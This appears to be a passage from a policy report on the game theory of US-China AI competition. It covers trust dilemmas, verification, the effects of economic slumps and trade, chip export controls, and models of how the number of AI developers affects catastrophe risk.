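Suppose one deal splits the yearly benefits 80–20, another splits them 20–80, and each state loses 1 for every year without a deal. The average wait for a deal is 2.5 years at a discount rate of 10% a year and 5 years at 5%. If a slump raises each state's yearly loss from 1 to 2, the average wait at the 10% rate falls to about 1.4 years.

Once they have agreed, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating stays hidden for a time Δ. A state will keep to a deal if

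rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

where a is its yearly payoff from cheating while the other complies, z its yearly payoff from the deal and c its cost of having no agreement. This is the earlier threshold in another form, since the discount factor that matters is the one for the time it takes the other side to notice. With a = 2, c = 1 and z = 0.2, a state that discounts at 10% a year will comply if the other side can detect cheating within about five years. At 50% a year, the limit is about one year. Better monitoring can therefore make up for impatience.

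A political crisis that shortens leaders' horizons may make them quicker to sign an agreement and quicker to break it, so an assessor should estimate the chance of reaching a deal separately from the chance that it lasts. Shorter AI timelines could also speed up bargaining, because Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will soon run out.

States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, so most serious talks take place where enforcement already looks feasible. The history of negotiations can therefore make disputes over terms look like the main obstacle, even if fear of cheating stopped many other talks from starting. Fearon thinks the model explains the early Cold War arms competition better than theories in which patience only helps cooperation. But the model limits states to two possible deals, while real negotiators can often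 find one in between.

Background conditions can also create deals that neither side would have considered before. Fearon's examples include new scientific knowledge, a change of governing party, domestic pressure over the cost of an arms race, and satellites that made it possible to monitor arms treaties.

### How much trust a side needs

In a trust dilemma, a side's confidence in its rival matters more than its discount factor. Let m be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back gives an expected payoff of mR + (1 − m)S, and racing gives mT + (1 − m)P. Holding back is better when

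m > (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a side gains by racing if its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing if its rival holds back. With R = 4, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 2, a side does better by holding back only if it is more than 2/3 confident that its rival will hold back too. If S, the payoff from being betrayed, falls to −2, it needs to be more than 0.8 confident. A government that is 75% sure its rival will hold back would therefore hold back in the first case and race in the second. A territorial dispute could lower S in this way by making it more dangerous to fall behind.

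Greater perceived danger has the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster convinces both governments that a race would leave each of them 1 point worse off than they had thought, whether one or both of them race. T, P and S all fall by 1, and the confidence needed falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

A large enough prize can turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) keeps R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 while raising T from 1 to 5, and the game changes when T reaches 3. By the formula above, the confidence needed is 1/3 when T is 1, 1/2 when T is 2, 2/3 when T is 2.5 and 1 when T is 3. Above 3, no level of confidence is enough in a single round.

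Verification can supply some of the missing confidence. Suppose a government thinks it 60% likely that its rival is holding back, and its inspectors would find a secret project, if there were one, 80% of the time. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%, which is enough in both cases above. If a diplomatic quarrel restricts the inspectors so that they would find a project only half the time, its confidence rises only to 75%. That is enough when being betrayed brings no extra loss, but not when it brings a payoff of −2.

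Inspections can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. A war scare makes such secrets more valuable, so it can cause governments to refuse inspections when they most need reassurance.

### Which game the race is

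Much of the debate about AI races is about whether they are prisoner's dilemmas or trust dilemmas. The answer determines how much a thaw in US-China relations could achieve by itself.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a race is dangerous in three ways on those assumptions.

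The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The project's size would make it hard to keep secret.

The second is loss of control. A system that could overpower every military could also overpower the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

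The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and that each would race only if it expected the other to.

They also argue that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. A state would then need only 1/9 confidence, or 11%, to hold back. (Their table prints the payoffs for racing alone and being left behind in an unusual order. Read in the standard way, it would make restraint better whatever the rival did.)

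Another of their examples gives a much higher figure. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, whatever happens next. A government concerned only with survival would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back too.

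The two examples differ mainly in how bad it is to be left behind. In the first, being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race, while in the second it is as bad as extinction. The second example fits better with the assumption of a decisive military advantage. So even if Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a trust dilemma, cooperation may require a great deal of trust.

Katzke and Futerman are more convincing on what verification could look for. A superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further checks. They doubt that states could control military AI in general, because it is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and will be in use throughout the economy. They acknowledge that a superintelligence project would be harder to detect if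 developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

Three RAND researchers set out the case for a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

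(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is the value of the better odds that a country gets by accelerating alone.

Suppose A = 20, B = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 2.5. Accelerating alone is worth 2, which is less than c, so this is a trust dilemma. If a trade war stops the loser from buying the winner's technology and B falls to 5, accelerating alone is worth 3 and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster then raises the perceived cost c to 3.5, the race becomes a trust dilemma again. A condition can therefore change which game the rivals are playing as well as their chances of cooperating in it.

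Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If each commits to one speed for the whole race, both can keep to normal development when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is a country's return in each round when neither accelerates and F its return when it accelerates alone. After the trade war in the example, with c still at 2.5, the second bracket is 0.5. Suppose a credit squeeze makes the return from accelerating 0.1 a year lower than the return from normal development. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the left side is about 0.06, and the squeeze is enough to keep both countries at normal speed. If the chance is 50%, the left side is 0.5, and the squeeze is far too small. The closer AGI seems, the less difference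 an ordinary slump will make.

Countries that can respond to each other's moves may cooperate even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose returns from ordinary AI are the same at either speed, and once one country accelerates, both do so until AGI arrives. The first to accelerate has better odds only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but it brings on the catastrophe cost c for certain. It will hold back if c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B), where 1 − p is the chance of AGI arriving in any round and (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the advantage of accelerating alone. With an advantage of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation can last as long as that chance is below one third.

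Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the competition worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential and other risks that build up over time.

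A third possibility is deadlock, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a laboratory game in which each player earns 2 from a round of mutual unsafe work and 1 from a round of mutual safe work. Without a risk of disaster, neither player would want an agreement to be safe. Over the whole race, two safe players earn 59 each, and two unsafe players earn 68 each if no disaster occurs, so the unsafe pair do worse only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. If governments believe the danger is below a threshold like this, better relations and inspections would give them no reason to stop racing.

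The three games differ mainly in how the perceived danger compares with the prize, and nobody has measured how the leaders of rival states see either one. Fearon thought disputes over which simple game fits a rivalry were often fruitless because analysts have no reliable way to assign the payoffs. It is more useful to work out how close a rivalry is to the boundary between two games. A modest shock could change the outcome near the boundary, but even a large one may do little when the prize far outweighs the danger.

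### When the race changes its own conditions

So far the background condition has affected the race, but not the other way around. However, years of racing may damage relations between two states, and the worse relations then become a background condition for their next decision.

Suppose relations between two states are either calm or tense. Each year, a calm relationship has a 10% chance of becoming tense, and a tense one has a 30% chance of becoming calm. In the long run, the share of calm years is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or 75%. If racing raises the chance of new tension to 20% and lowers the chance of recovery to 15%, the share falls to 0.15/(0.2 + 0.15), or 43%. If the states hold back in calm years and race in tense ones, the share is 60%.

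These shares take time to emerge. If the chance of a calm year is 75% when the race begins, it is still 56% two years later. Someone assessing the next two years should use that figure instead of the long-run share.

The prospect of worse relations may itself persuade rivals to hold back, if they care enough about later years. The loss from racing can be measured by starting in a calm year and adding up future calm years at their discounted values. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is about 8.0 if both states hold back and 5.7 if they race, so racing reduces it by the equivalent of 2.4 calm years. With a discount factor of 0.45, as for the leader with a 50% chance of losing office, the loss is only about 0.1.

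In a stochastic game, the players' choices affect the payoffs of later rounds. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) simulated populations of players who copy successful strategies. In each round, a player can cooperate by giving up 1 point to provide a benefit to the other player. The benefit is 2 points if both players cooperated in the previous round and 1.2 otherwise. Cooperation became common, although it stayed rare when the benefit was fixed at either value. Defectors lost out both because other players stopped cooperating with them and because everyone moved to the less valuable game.

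Hilbe and colleagues explain this with a strategy that cooperates only after a round in which both players made the same choice. With a fixed benefit b and a cost c, the strategy is stable if b ≥ 2c. If mutual cooperation leads to a benefit b₁ and mutual defection to a smaller benefit b₂, it is stable if

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

With benefits of 2 and 1.2, the left side is 2.8, above the 2 required. If the benefit instead took each value half the time at random, whatever the players did, only its average of 1.6 would count, and the strategy would not be stable. A condition that changes regardless of what rivals do therefore helps cooperation less than one that improves when they cooperate and worsens when they don't.

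Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection reduces the benefits. In simulations with four players, cooperation reached 90% when the reduction was immediate, 77% when it was gradual and 68% when it was delayed, compared with 15% when defection had no effect on the benefits. An AI race probably damages trade or diplomacy slowly, so the 77% and 68% figures seem more relevant.

*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) studies players who each interact with k neighbours. Cooperation succeeds if b/c > k − k′, where k′ measures the effect of the changing game. Even a slight difference between the games played in good and bad conditions can lower this threshold considerably. But *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) finds that changing games can also hinder cooperation, depending on the dilemma and on who interacts with whom. Most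 of these results, like those of Han and colleagues, assume that successful strategies spread, an assumption that suits start-ups better than governments.

Rivals do not always cooperate more when they know what condition they are in. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that cooperation sometimes requires precise information about the state of the environment and is sometimes most common without any. An assessor modelling a gradual change in relations should therefore specify what each side knows about the change, and test whether the result differs if one side notices it late.

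## Judging economic conditions between rival states

Researchers have studied how hard times and trade affect rivals, using diplomatic history, statistics on wars and tariffs, and experiments on students and office workers. None of this evidence comes from AI competition, so before using a finding, an assessor needs a plausible account of how it would apply to the AI race.

### Economic crises and the end of rivalries

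*The politics of peace* (Clary, 2015) examines why rival states sometimes make peace. Clary argues that an economic crisis forces leaders to reconsider policies they would otherwise continue, including hostility towards a rival. But in his account, leaders can change course only if there are no strong veto players, meaning people or institutions inside the government that can block a new policy.

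Clary tested this on the histories of four rivalries: the United States and the Soviet Union, China and the Soviet Union, China and the United States, and India and Pakistan. He also collected data on more than 100 rivalries since the Second World War, 67 of which had ended. Rivalries were more than three times as likely to end when there was economic need and there were no veto players as when conditions were unfavourable.

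A threefold increase in the chance of peace may still leave peace unlikely. If a rivalry has a 2% chance of ending each year in unfavourable conditions and a 6% chance in favourable ones, its chance of ending within five years is about 10% in the first case and 27% in the second. Clary's figure also combines the effects of an economic crisis and the absence of veto players, so it doesn't measure the effect of a crisis alone.

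The history of India and Pakistan suggests that an economic crisis alone does little to bring peace between rivals. In *The Difficult Politics of Peace and the India-Pakistan Rivalry* (2014), Clary found that downturns had led to attempts at reconciliation, but that veto players had undermined them. He developed this idea in a later book, *The Difficult Politics of Peace*, arguing that leaders need firm control of foreign policy to make peace, but that a conflict can escalate even when control is divided. In a review of the book, Naseemullah (2024) raises the case of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014. Modi has this control, but may not want to negotiate with Pakistan because of his nationalism.

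In an AI race, Clary's argument depends mainly on the cost of racing. The pressure to save money may be weaker than in the rivalries he studied, because private investors pay for much of AI development, and a government saves little by slowing down work that it doesn't fund. But opening a channel for reporting incidents is much easier than ending a rivalry, so an economic crisis too mild to bring peace might still be enough to start talks.

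### A laboratory rivalry with a shrinking prize

Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *War and Peace*. They paired 296 students at Shandong University in China for a game of 21 rounds. In each round, players split a pot of tokens equally if neither challenged the other. If either did, 10% of the pot disappeared and the players divided the rest according to their strength. Each challenger also paid 1% of the original pot.

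One player represented an established power, whose share of the total strength fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 as the share of the other player, a rising power, grew from 0.2 to 0.8. The pot grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens over the game for some pairs, shrank from 30,000 to 10,000 for others, and stayed at 20,000 for the rest.

A player with strength s who challenges a peaceful rival gets 0.9s − 0.01 of the pot, compared with 0.5 from keeping the peace. A challenge therefore earns more than peace when s is above about 0.57, however large the pot is. If the players cared only about their own earnings and reasoned perfectly, they would come into conflict in 16 of the 21 rounds, or 76%, in every version of the game.

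The students behaved differently:

| Pot | Rounds with a conflict | Established powers that challenged in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Constant | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Growing | 58.4% | 56.0% |

The difference in conflict between the shrinking and growing pots is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the difference between the constant and growing pots could easily be (p = 0.333). The experiment therefore supports the claim that growth is safer than decline more strongly than the claim that growth is safer than stability.

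Jiang and colleagues think that the established powers held back because they hoped the rising powers would return the favour. The payoffs show why this hope would matter more when the pot was growing. An established power could gain about 11,300 tokens by challenging in each of the first eight rounds, but it would lose about 48,900 if the rising power then challenged in each of the last eight. With a shrinking pot, it could gain about 25,600 early on and lose only about 23,200 later, so challenging early would have earned it more than holding back, even if the rising power were certain to return the favour.

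Early conflict also predicted later conflict. Pairs that had a conflict in the first round had one in 78% of the remaining rounds, compared with 38% for the other pairs. Some of this gap probably reflects the players' characters, since an aggressive player is likely to challenge in both early and late rounds.

Jiang and colleagues also surveyed 813 Americans in January 2025. On average, respondents put the chance of US-China tensions escalating into conflict within ten years at 45% if the world economy declined and 32% if it grew. Everyone answered for both scenarios, which may have hinted at the expected answer, but the gap was still nine percentage points in responses to the first scenario each person saw. The survey shows what the American public expects, which is weak evidence about what either government would do.

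### Present hardship and expected decline

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Clary studied leaders already in a crisis, while Jiang and colleagues studied students who expected their prospects to change. The students who faced decline began with three times as many tokens to divide as those who faced growth.

The earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why timing matters. Its payoffs were 5 for racing alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R) and 1 for a mutual race (P). Now multiply this year's payoffs by m and all later payoffs by f. Holding back is worthwhile when

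δ ≥ m(T − R)/[m(T − R) + f(R − P)].

| Economic outlook | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| No slump, or a permanent slump that has already begun | 0.50 |
| Payoffs 20% lower this year and normal afterwards | 0.44 |
| Payoffs normal this year and 20% lower afterwards | 0.56 |

Cooperation is easier during a slump that everyone expects to end, because cheating gains a state less now and puts more at risk later. It is harder when everyone expects a slump to come, because the reverse is true. A state in the second year of a recession may therefore behave in the opposite way to a state that fears a recession next year.

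The table also shows that this effect may be small. If both rivals have a discount factor of 0.9, they can cooperate in all three cases. The pot in the experiment shrank by about 5% a round on average, much faster than forecasters usually expect any large economy to shrink in a year. Expected decline is unlikely to change the outcome of an AI race through this effect unless the rivals are already close to the threshold.

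The leaders Clary studied could negotiate, while the students could not talk to each other. The leaders also had to find the money for their armies, but a challenge in the experiment always cost the same share of the pot, so the rivalry never became unaffordable. The experiment therefore leaves out the pressure that Clary thinks moves leaders towards peace. However, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned students to the three versions, so they can be more confident about what caused the difference.

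The findings conflict over how leaders respond to a deep slump with no end in sight. Clary's theory predicts that a leader free of veto players will seek peace, while the experiment suggests that the stronger side will take what it can before the slump leaves less to take. The Soviet Union faced such a slump in the late 1980s and chose conciliation, partly because the arms race was a heavy burden on its economy. One case can't settle the matter, but the response may depend on whether leaders see the rivalry as a cause of their economic trouble or as a way out of it.

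### Restraint when hardship is shared

Governments often raise trade barriers in a slump to protect their own industries. *Cooperation in Hard Times* (Davis and Pelc, 2017) found that this response is smaller when their trading partners are also in crisis. The paper covers measures that governments took to protect particular industries between 1996 and 2011, such as extra duties on goods that foreign firms sold unusually cheaply. The pattern also held for tariff increases and for crises before 2008.

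World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow much of this protection, but Davis and Pelc think governments held back because they feared retaliation. A trading partner in a slump is more likely to retaliate, and retaliation does more damage to a weak economy that needs exports to recover. Governments also remembered the spiral of retaliation that the United States set off with its Smoot–Hawley tariff in 1930.

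Davis and Pelc point out that countries still turn to protection when they face a crisis alone. Other scholars suggest that governments have lost faith in protectionism, or that companies with suppliers abroad no longer want it, but neither change would explain why a shared crisis has a different effect.

Governments could see each other's new tariffs and respond quickly, and the WTO helped by monitoring trade measures. A secret AI project is much harder to detect, so a shared slump is more likely to discourage an open move, such as a new ban on chip exports, than hidden work on a more powerful model. The governments that Davis and Pelc studied also had a trade system to protect, whereas AI rivals would first have to agree on what counts as restraint.

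If only one state is in a slump, this shared fear of retaliation is weaker. The slump may also change the lead in the race, which affects the willingness to pause in Roussel and colleagues' model.

### Suspicion and quarrels abroad

Bad economic news can also make people think that one person's gain must be another's loss. *We're less likely to collaborate in bad economic times* (Sirola, 2018) describes a survey of almost 60,000 people in 51 countries over 17 years. Respondents in weaker economies were more likely to agree that people can get rich only at others' expense.

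Sirola and her colleagues then ran two experiments with employees of American organisations. Some employees read that the economy was doing well, and others read that a downturn was likely. Those who read about a downturn thought in more zero-sum terms and said they would be less inclined to help their coworkers, even though helping would not have harmed their own prospects. In separate research, Sirola found that people who read about a possible downturn were less willing to join a promising project if a partner might exploit them.

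The second finding applies more closely to an AI race because it concerns trust in a partner who might cheat. Suppose a government will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too, as in the earlier trust dilemma example. If bad economic news reduced its confidence from 70% to 60%, it would race. Nobody has measured such a drop among national leaders, who have intelligence agencies and diplomats to inform them. The experiments may be a better guide to whether engineers at rival companies would share safety findings during a downturn.

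Leaders may also start a dispute abroad to distract voters from trouble at home, which political scientists call diversionary conflict. There is some evidence that a weak economy causes trouble at home. *The Temporal Links between Conflict and Economic Activity* (2002) uses data on 152 countries from 1950 to 1992 and finds that a recession significantly raises the probability of conflict within a country. The evidence that trouble at home leads to conflict abroad is mixed.

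*Economic slowdowns and international conflict* (2024) finds that between 1950 and 2010, states were more likely to start military conflicts when their growth slowed. It also argues that these states would target junior trade partners, which are less able to retaliate. An equally powerful AI rival would be a poor target by that reasoning.

Other studies find that the effect depends on a leader's political position. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler and colleagues (2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that recessions made leaders more likely to start conflicts only if they could run again. *Democracy and Diversion* found that in industrialised democracies between 1950 and 1997, poor economic conditions were more likely to lead to disputes under minority governments and divided parties, which struggle to pass economic reforms. This fits well with Clary's theory,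 since a weak government in a slump has more reason to start a dispute and is less able to make peace.

Potential targets may also anticipate a diversionary conflict and avoid confrontation. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* finds qualified support for this among rivals of the United States. If targets do avoid confrontation, leaders have fewer chances to start a diversionary conflict, so the number of conflicts understates how often leaders are tempted to start one.

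Speeding up an AI project is a slow way to distract voters, who may not hear of it. Trying to distract voters seems more likely to affect an AI race indirectly, when a quarrel over something else makes each government trust the other less.

### What trade gives rivals to lose

The oldest economic argument for peace is that states avoid war with their trading partners because they would lose the trade. This argument applies to an AI race only if racing puts trade at risk. Suppose trade is worth 4 a year to each side, and a side that races has a 25% chance each year of losing that year's trade. The expected loss of 1 lowers T from 5 to 4 and P from 1 to 0, so the discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the chance is only 5%, the discount factor needed falls only to 0.45.

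The smaller chance seems more realistic for the United States and China, which have continued to trade heavily while competing in AI. An assessor should therefore look for evidence that a government would restrict trade in response to its rival's AI development, because the total value of trade is a poor indicator of this.

In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) doubt that fear of losing trade prevents many military disputes. They imagine two states competing for $100, with equal chances of winning a war that costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. States fight because they misjudge what each other will accept, and each has a reason to bluff.

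Suppose war would also cost each state $10 in lost trade. Each should now accept as little as $20 to avoid war. But each knows that the other now has more to lose, so it may demand more. Trade makes war more expensive, but it doesn't remove the bluffing that leads to war.

Gartzke and colleagues argue that economic ties help prevent conflict by letting states show that they are serious without using force. A government that imposes sanctions at its own expense is more believable than one that only threatens them. In their statistical tests, financial and monetary ties usually predicted fewer military disputes, whereas trade had a marginal effect or none. They think investors react more strongly than traders to political risk. In an AI agreement, a government could use such sanctions to show that it would punish a breach, provided that the two economies were still connected enough for sanctions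 to hurt both.

The wider evidence on trade and peace is mixed. Gartzke and colleagues cite studies by Oneal and Russett that found fewer disputes between states that traded more, and work by Barbieri that found more conflict. Companies avoid trading with countries where they expect trouble, so peace may be a cause of trade as well as a result of it. *Rivalries war and trade* finds that accounting for long-standing rivalries reduces the estimated damage of war to trade by nearly 35%, so much of the apparent effect of fighting may come from hostility that already existed.

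### When dependence becomes a weapon

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state's expectations about future trade matter more than how much it trades now. Dependence on trade encourages peace while the state expects that trade to continue, but encourages conflict once it fears that its partners will cut it off. On this view, a highly dependent state that had been peaceful could become dangerous within a year, even if its imports had not yet changed.

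*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains where such fears might come from. In its model, a dominant state can limit a weaker challenger's access to resources or take part of its output, and cannot credibly promise not to, so the challenger invests less. In the simplest version, the challenger expects to keep a share of its output equal to its chance of winning a war.

Suppose an investment of I produces 20√I. A state that keeps all the output invests 100 and produces 200, for a surplus of 100. A challenger that keeps half invests 25 and produces 100, so the total surplus falls to 75. If it keeps 30%, it invests 9 and produces 60, and the surplus falls to 51. War occurs in the model if the future surplus lost under peace exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

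Monteiro and Debs use the model to explain why Germany and Japan went to war against stronger powers in the Second World War. They expect less danger of war if the challenger has a large sphere of influence, or if institutions such as the WTO discourage the dominant state from singling out one country. Their theory is about war, but a state that loses access to advanced chips could respond less drastically by building its own.

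American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show how quickly rival states can use trade against each other. In April 2025, the United States began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course in July. Also in April, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. In October it announced much broader rules, including case-by-case reviews of exports for making advanced chips. After the two presidents met later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions. In January 2026, the United States eased its licensing policy for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

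The events of October 2025 fit the argument that mutual dependence encourages restraint, since each side could seriously harm the other and both backed down. But they backed down from trade restrictions, and neither agreed to slow its AI development.

Using such leverage also tends to weaken it. A government whose supply has been threatened will pay for its own mines, factories or stockpiles. If its dependence then fell by 20% a year, the rival would lose about half its leverage in three years. Kilian's claim that American restrictions sped up Chinese chip manufacturing fits this pattern. Once each side can manage without the other's supplies, both have less to lose from an unrestrained race.

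Chip controls have conflicting effects. They make racing more expensive for China, but they may also widen the American lead and make China less willing to agree to a pause. However, they also allow the United States to offer more chip sales in exchange for verified limits on the chips' use. China could offer a secure supply of rare earths in return. How believable these offers are depends on how often each side has already changed its rules.

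### Four questions about a slump

An assessor can use four questions to judge which way a slump is likely to push.

1. **Who is hurt?** Estimate the damage to each state separately, and find out who pays for its AI development. A slump that strains a government's budget may have little effect on companies that can still raise money from investors.
2. **Is it shared?** A shared slump gives both governments more reason to avoid open economic measures that invite retaliation. A slump in one state alone may change the lead, so check whether that state was already behind.
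3. **Is it expected to last?** Use forecasts that leaders had at the time of the decision. A slump that they expect to end soon favours cooperation slightly, while an expected decline that has not yet begun works against it.
4. **Does AI look like the remedy?** If leaders believe that AI will restore growth, the slump raises the prize as well as the cost of racing.

The answer to the fourth question can reverse the conclusion drawn from the others. Suppose a slump raises the cost of racing as much as more expensive electricity did in the earlier example, where the discount factor needed for cooperation fell from 0.5 to 0.375. If the slump also makes leaders value winning more, so that T rises by 1, the discount factor needed returns to 0.5. Any further rise in T makes cooperation harder than it was before the slump. With these payoffs, the slump helps cooperation only if T rises by less than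 twice the increase in the cost of racing.

Budgets are a better guide to what leaders believe than speeches about innovation. If a government in a slump cuts AI spending along with everything else, it probably sees the race as one more expense, and its rivals have a good opportunity to propose talks. If it protects or increases AI spending while cutting the rest, the slump has probably made it less willing to hold back on AI development.

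## Judging money and market structure among AI developers

Besides straining government budgets, a slump changes how much money AI companies have and how many survive. Economists have modelled how these changes affect a company's willingness to hold back, and the events of 2026 are a first, rather messy test.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe. If more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. More resources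 per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on which side of the critical number the market is on.

The following version is simpler than theirs but gives the same pattern. N companies share resources M equally, so each has m = M/N. A company that puts a share z of its resources into speed reaches AGI at a rate of mz per year, and its AGI causes doom with probability z. The company gains V if it is first and its AGI is safe. Doom costs every company D, whoever causes it. If each rival puts a share y into speed and the discount rate is ρ, the company's expected payoff is

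[mz(V − z(V + D)) − (N − 1)my²D] / [ρ + mz + (N − 1)my].

The first term on top is what the company expects from its own AGI, and the second is what it expects to lose from its rivals'. Each company chooses the z that gives it the highest payoff. In equilibrium they all choose the same share, which solves

ρ[V − 2z(V + D)] + Mz[(1 − 1/N)(1 − z)V − z(V + D)] = 0.

The critical number of companies is then 2 + V/D, where V is the value of a safe win and D is each company's loss from doom. If V is 2, D is 1, the discount rate is 5% a year and M is 0.6, the critical number is four.

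| Companies | Risk of doom when AGI arrives | Average wait for AGI | Each company's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk of doom if all resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.6% | 6.0 years | +0.45 | 26.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 5.0 years | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 36.0% | 4.6 years | −0.20 | 36.4% |

When eight companies compete and none knows which will be first, each expects to lose 0.20 when AGI arrives. A company that dropped out would expect to lose 0.36, because it could no longer win but a rival's disaster would still hurt it. Dziuda likewise explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that companies that will suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate".

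In this version, extra resources have opposite effects with two companies and with eight, because of discounting. When there are two, they look forward to AGI, so impatience tempts them to hurry. With more resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so they put a larger share into safety. When there are eight, they would rather delay AGI, which restrains them a little. More resources bring AGI closer whatever any one company does, so each has less reason for restraint.

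A slump that closes companies therefore differs from one that only shrinks their budgets. If four of the eight companies closed, the risk would fall from 36.0% to 33.3%, whether the survivors took over the failed companies' resources or those resources disappeared. The average wait would be 5 years if the survivors took over the resources and 10 years if the resources disappeared. But if there were only two companies and a slump halved their budgets, the risk would rise from 27.6% to 28.9%. The size of these effects depends on the invented numbers and on the simple formula for doom.

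Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project can each improve welfare under some conditions. Limits on computing power could backfire where few companies compete, because those companies would also have fewer resources for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could be a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful.

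Of the model's assumptions, the fixed pool fits 2026 least well, since a new AI company often brings new investors and buys more chips. Consolidation also puts more power in fewer hands, a danger that Katzke and Futerman stress and that a calculation of doom risk leaves out. Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one cannot show whether a promise to slow down would last.

### The price of one month's delay

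Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each developer its own computing power, so a new developer adds to the total. Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. The measure is the hazard of catastrophe added up over the period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A developer in a race accepts the delay only if it lowers this total by at least

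Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is now the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. If a rule slowed all developers equally, a reduction of r would be enough, because nobody would lose ground to a rival.

With three developers, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing developer requires a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule. If more expensive credit made companies discount the future twice as heavily, the racing developer's requirement would rise only to 0.090. Most of the requirement comes from the contest for the prize, so in this model a change in the cost of credit matters much less than a change in the prize or in the number of rivals.

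In Gan's main example, developers put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three developers would choose 50%. The direction of these results is therefore more informative than their size. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the reduction that a racing developer requires falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

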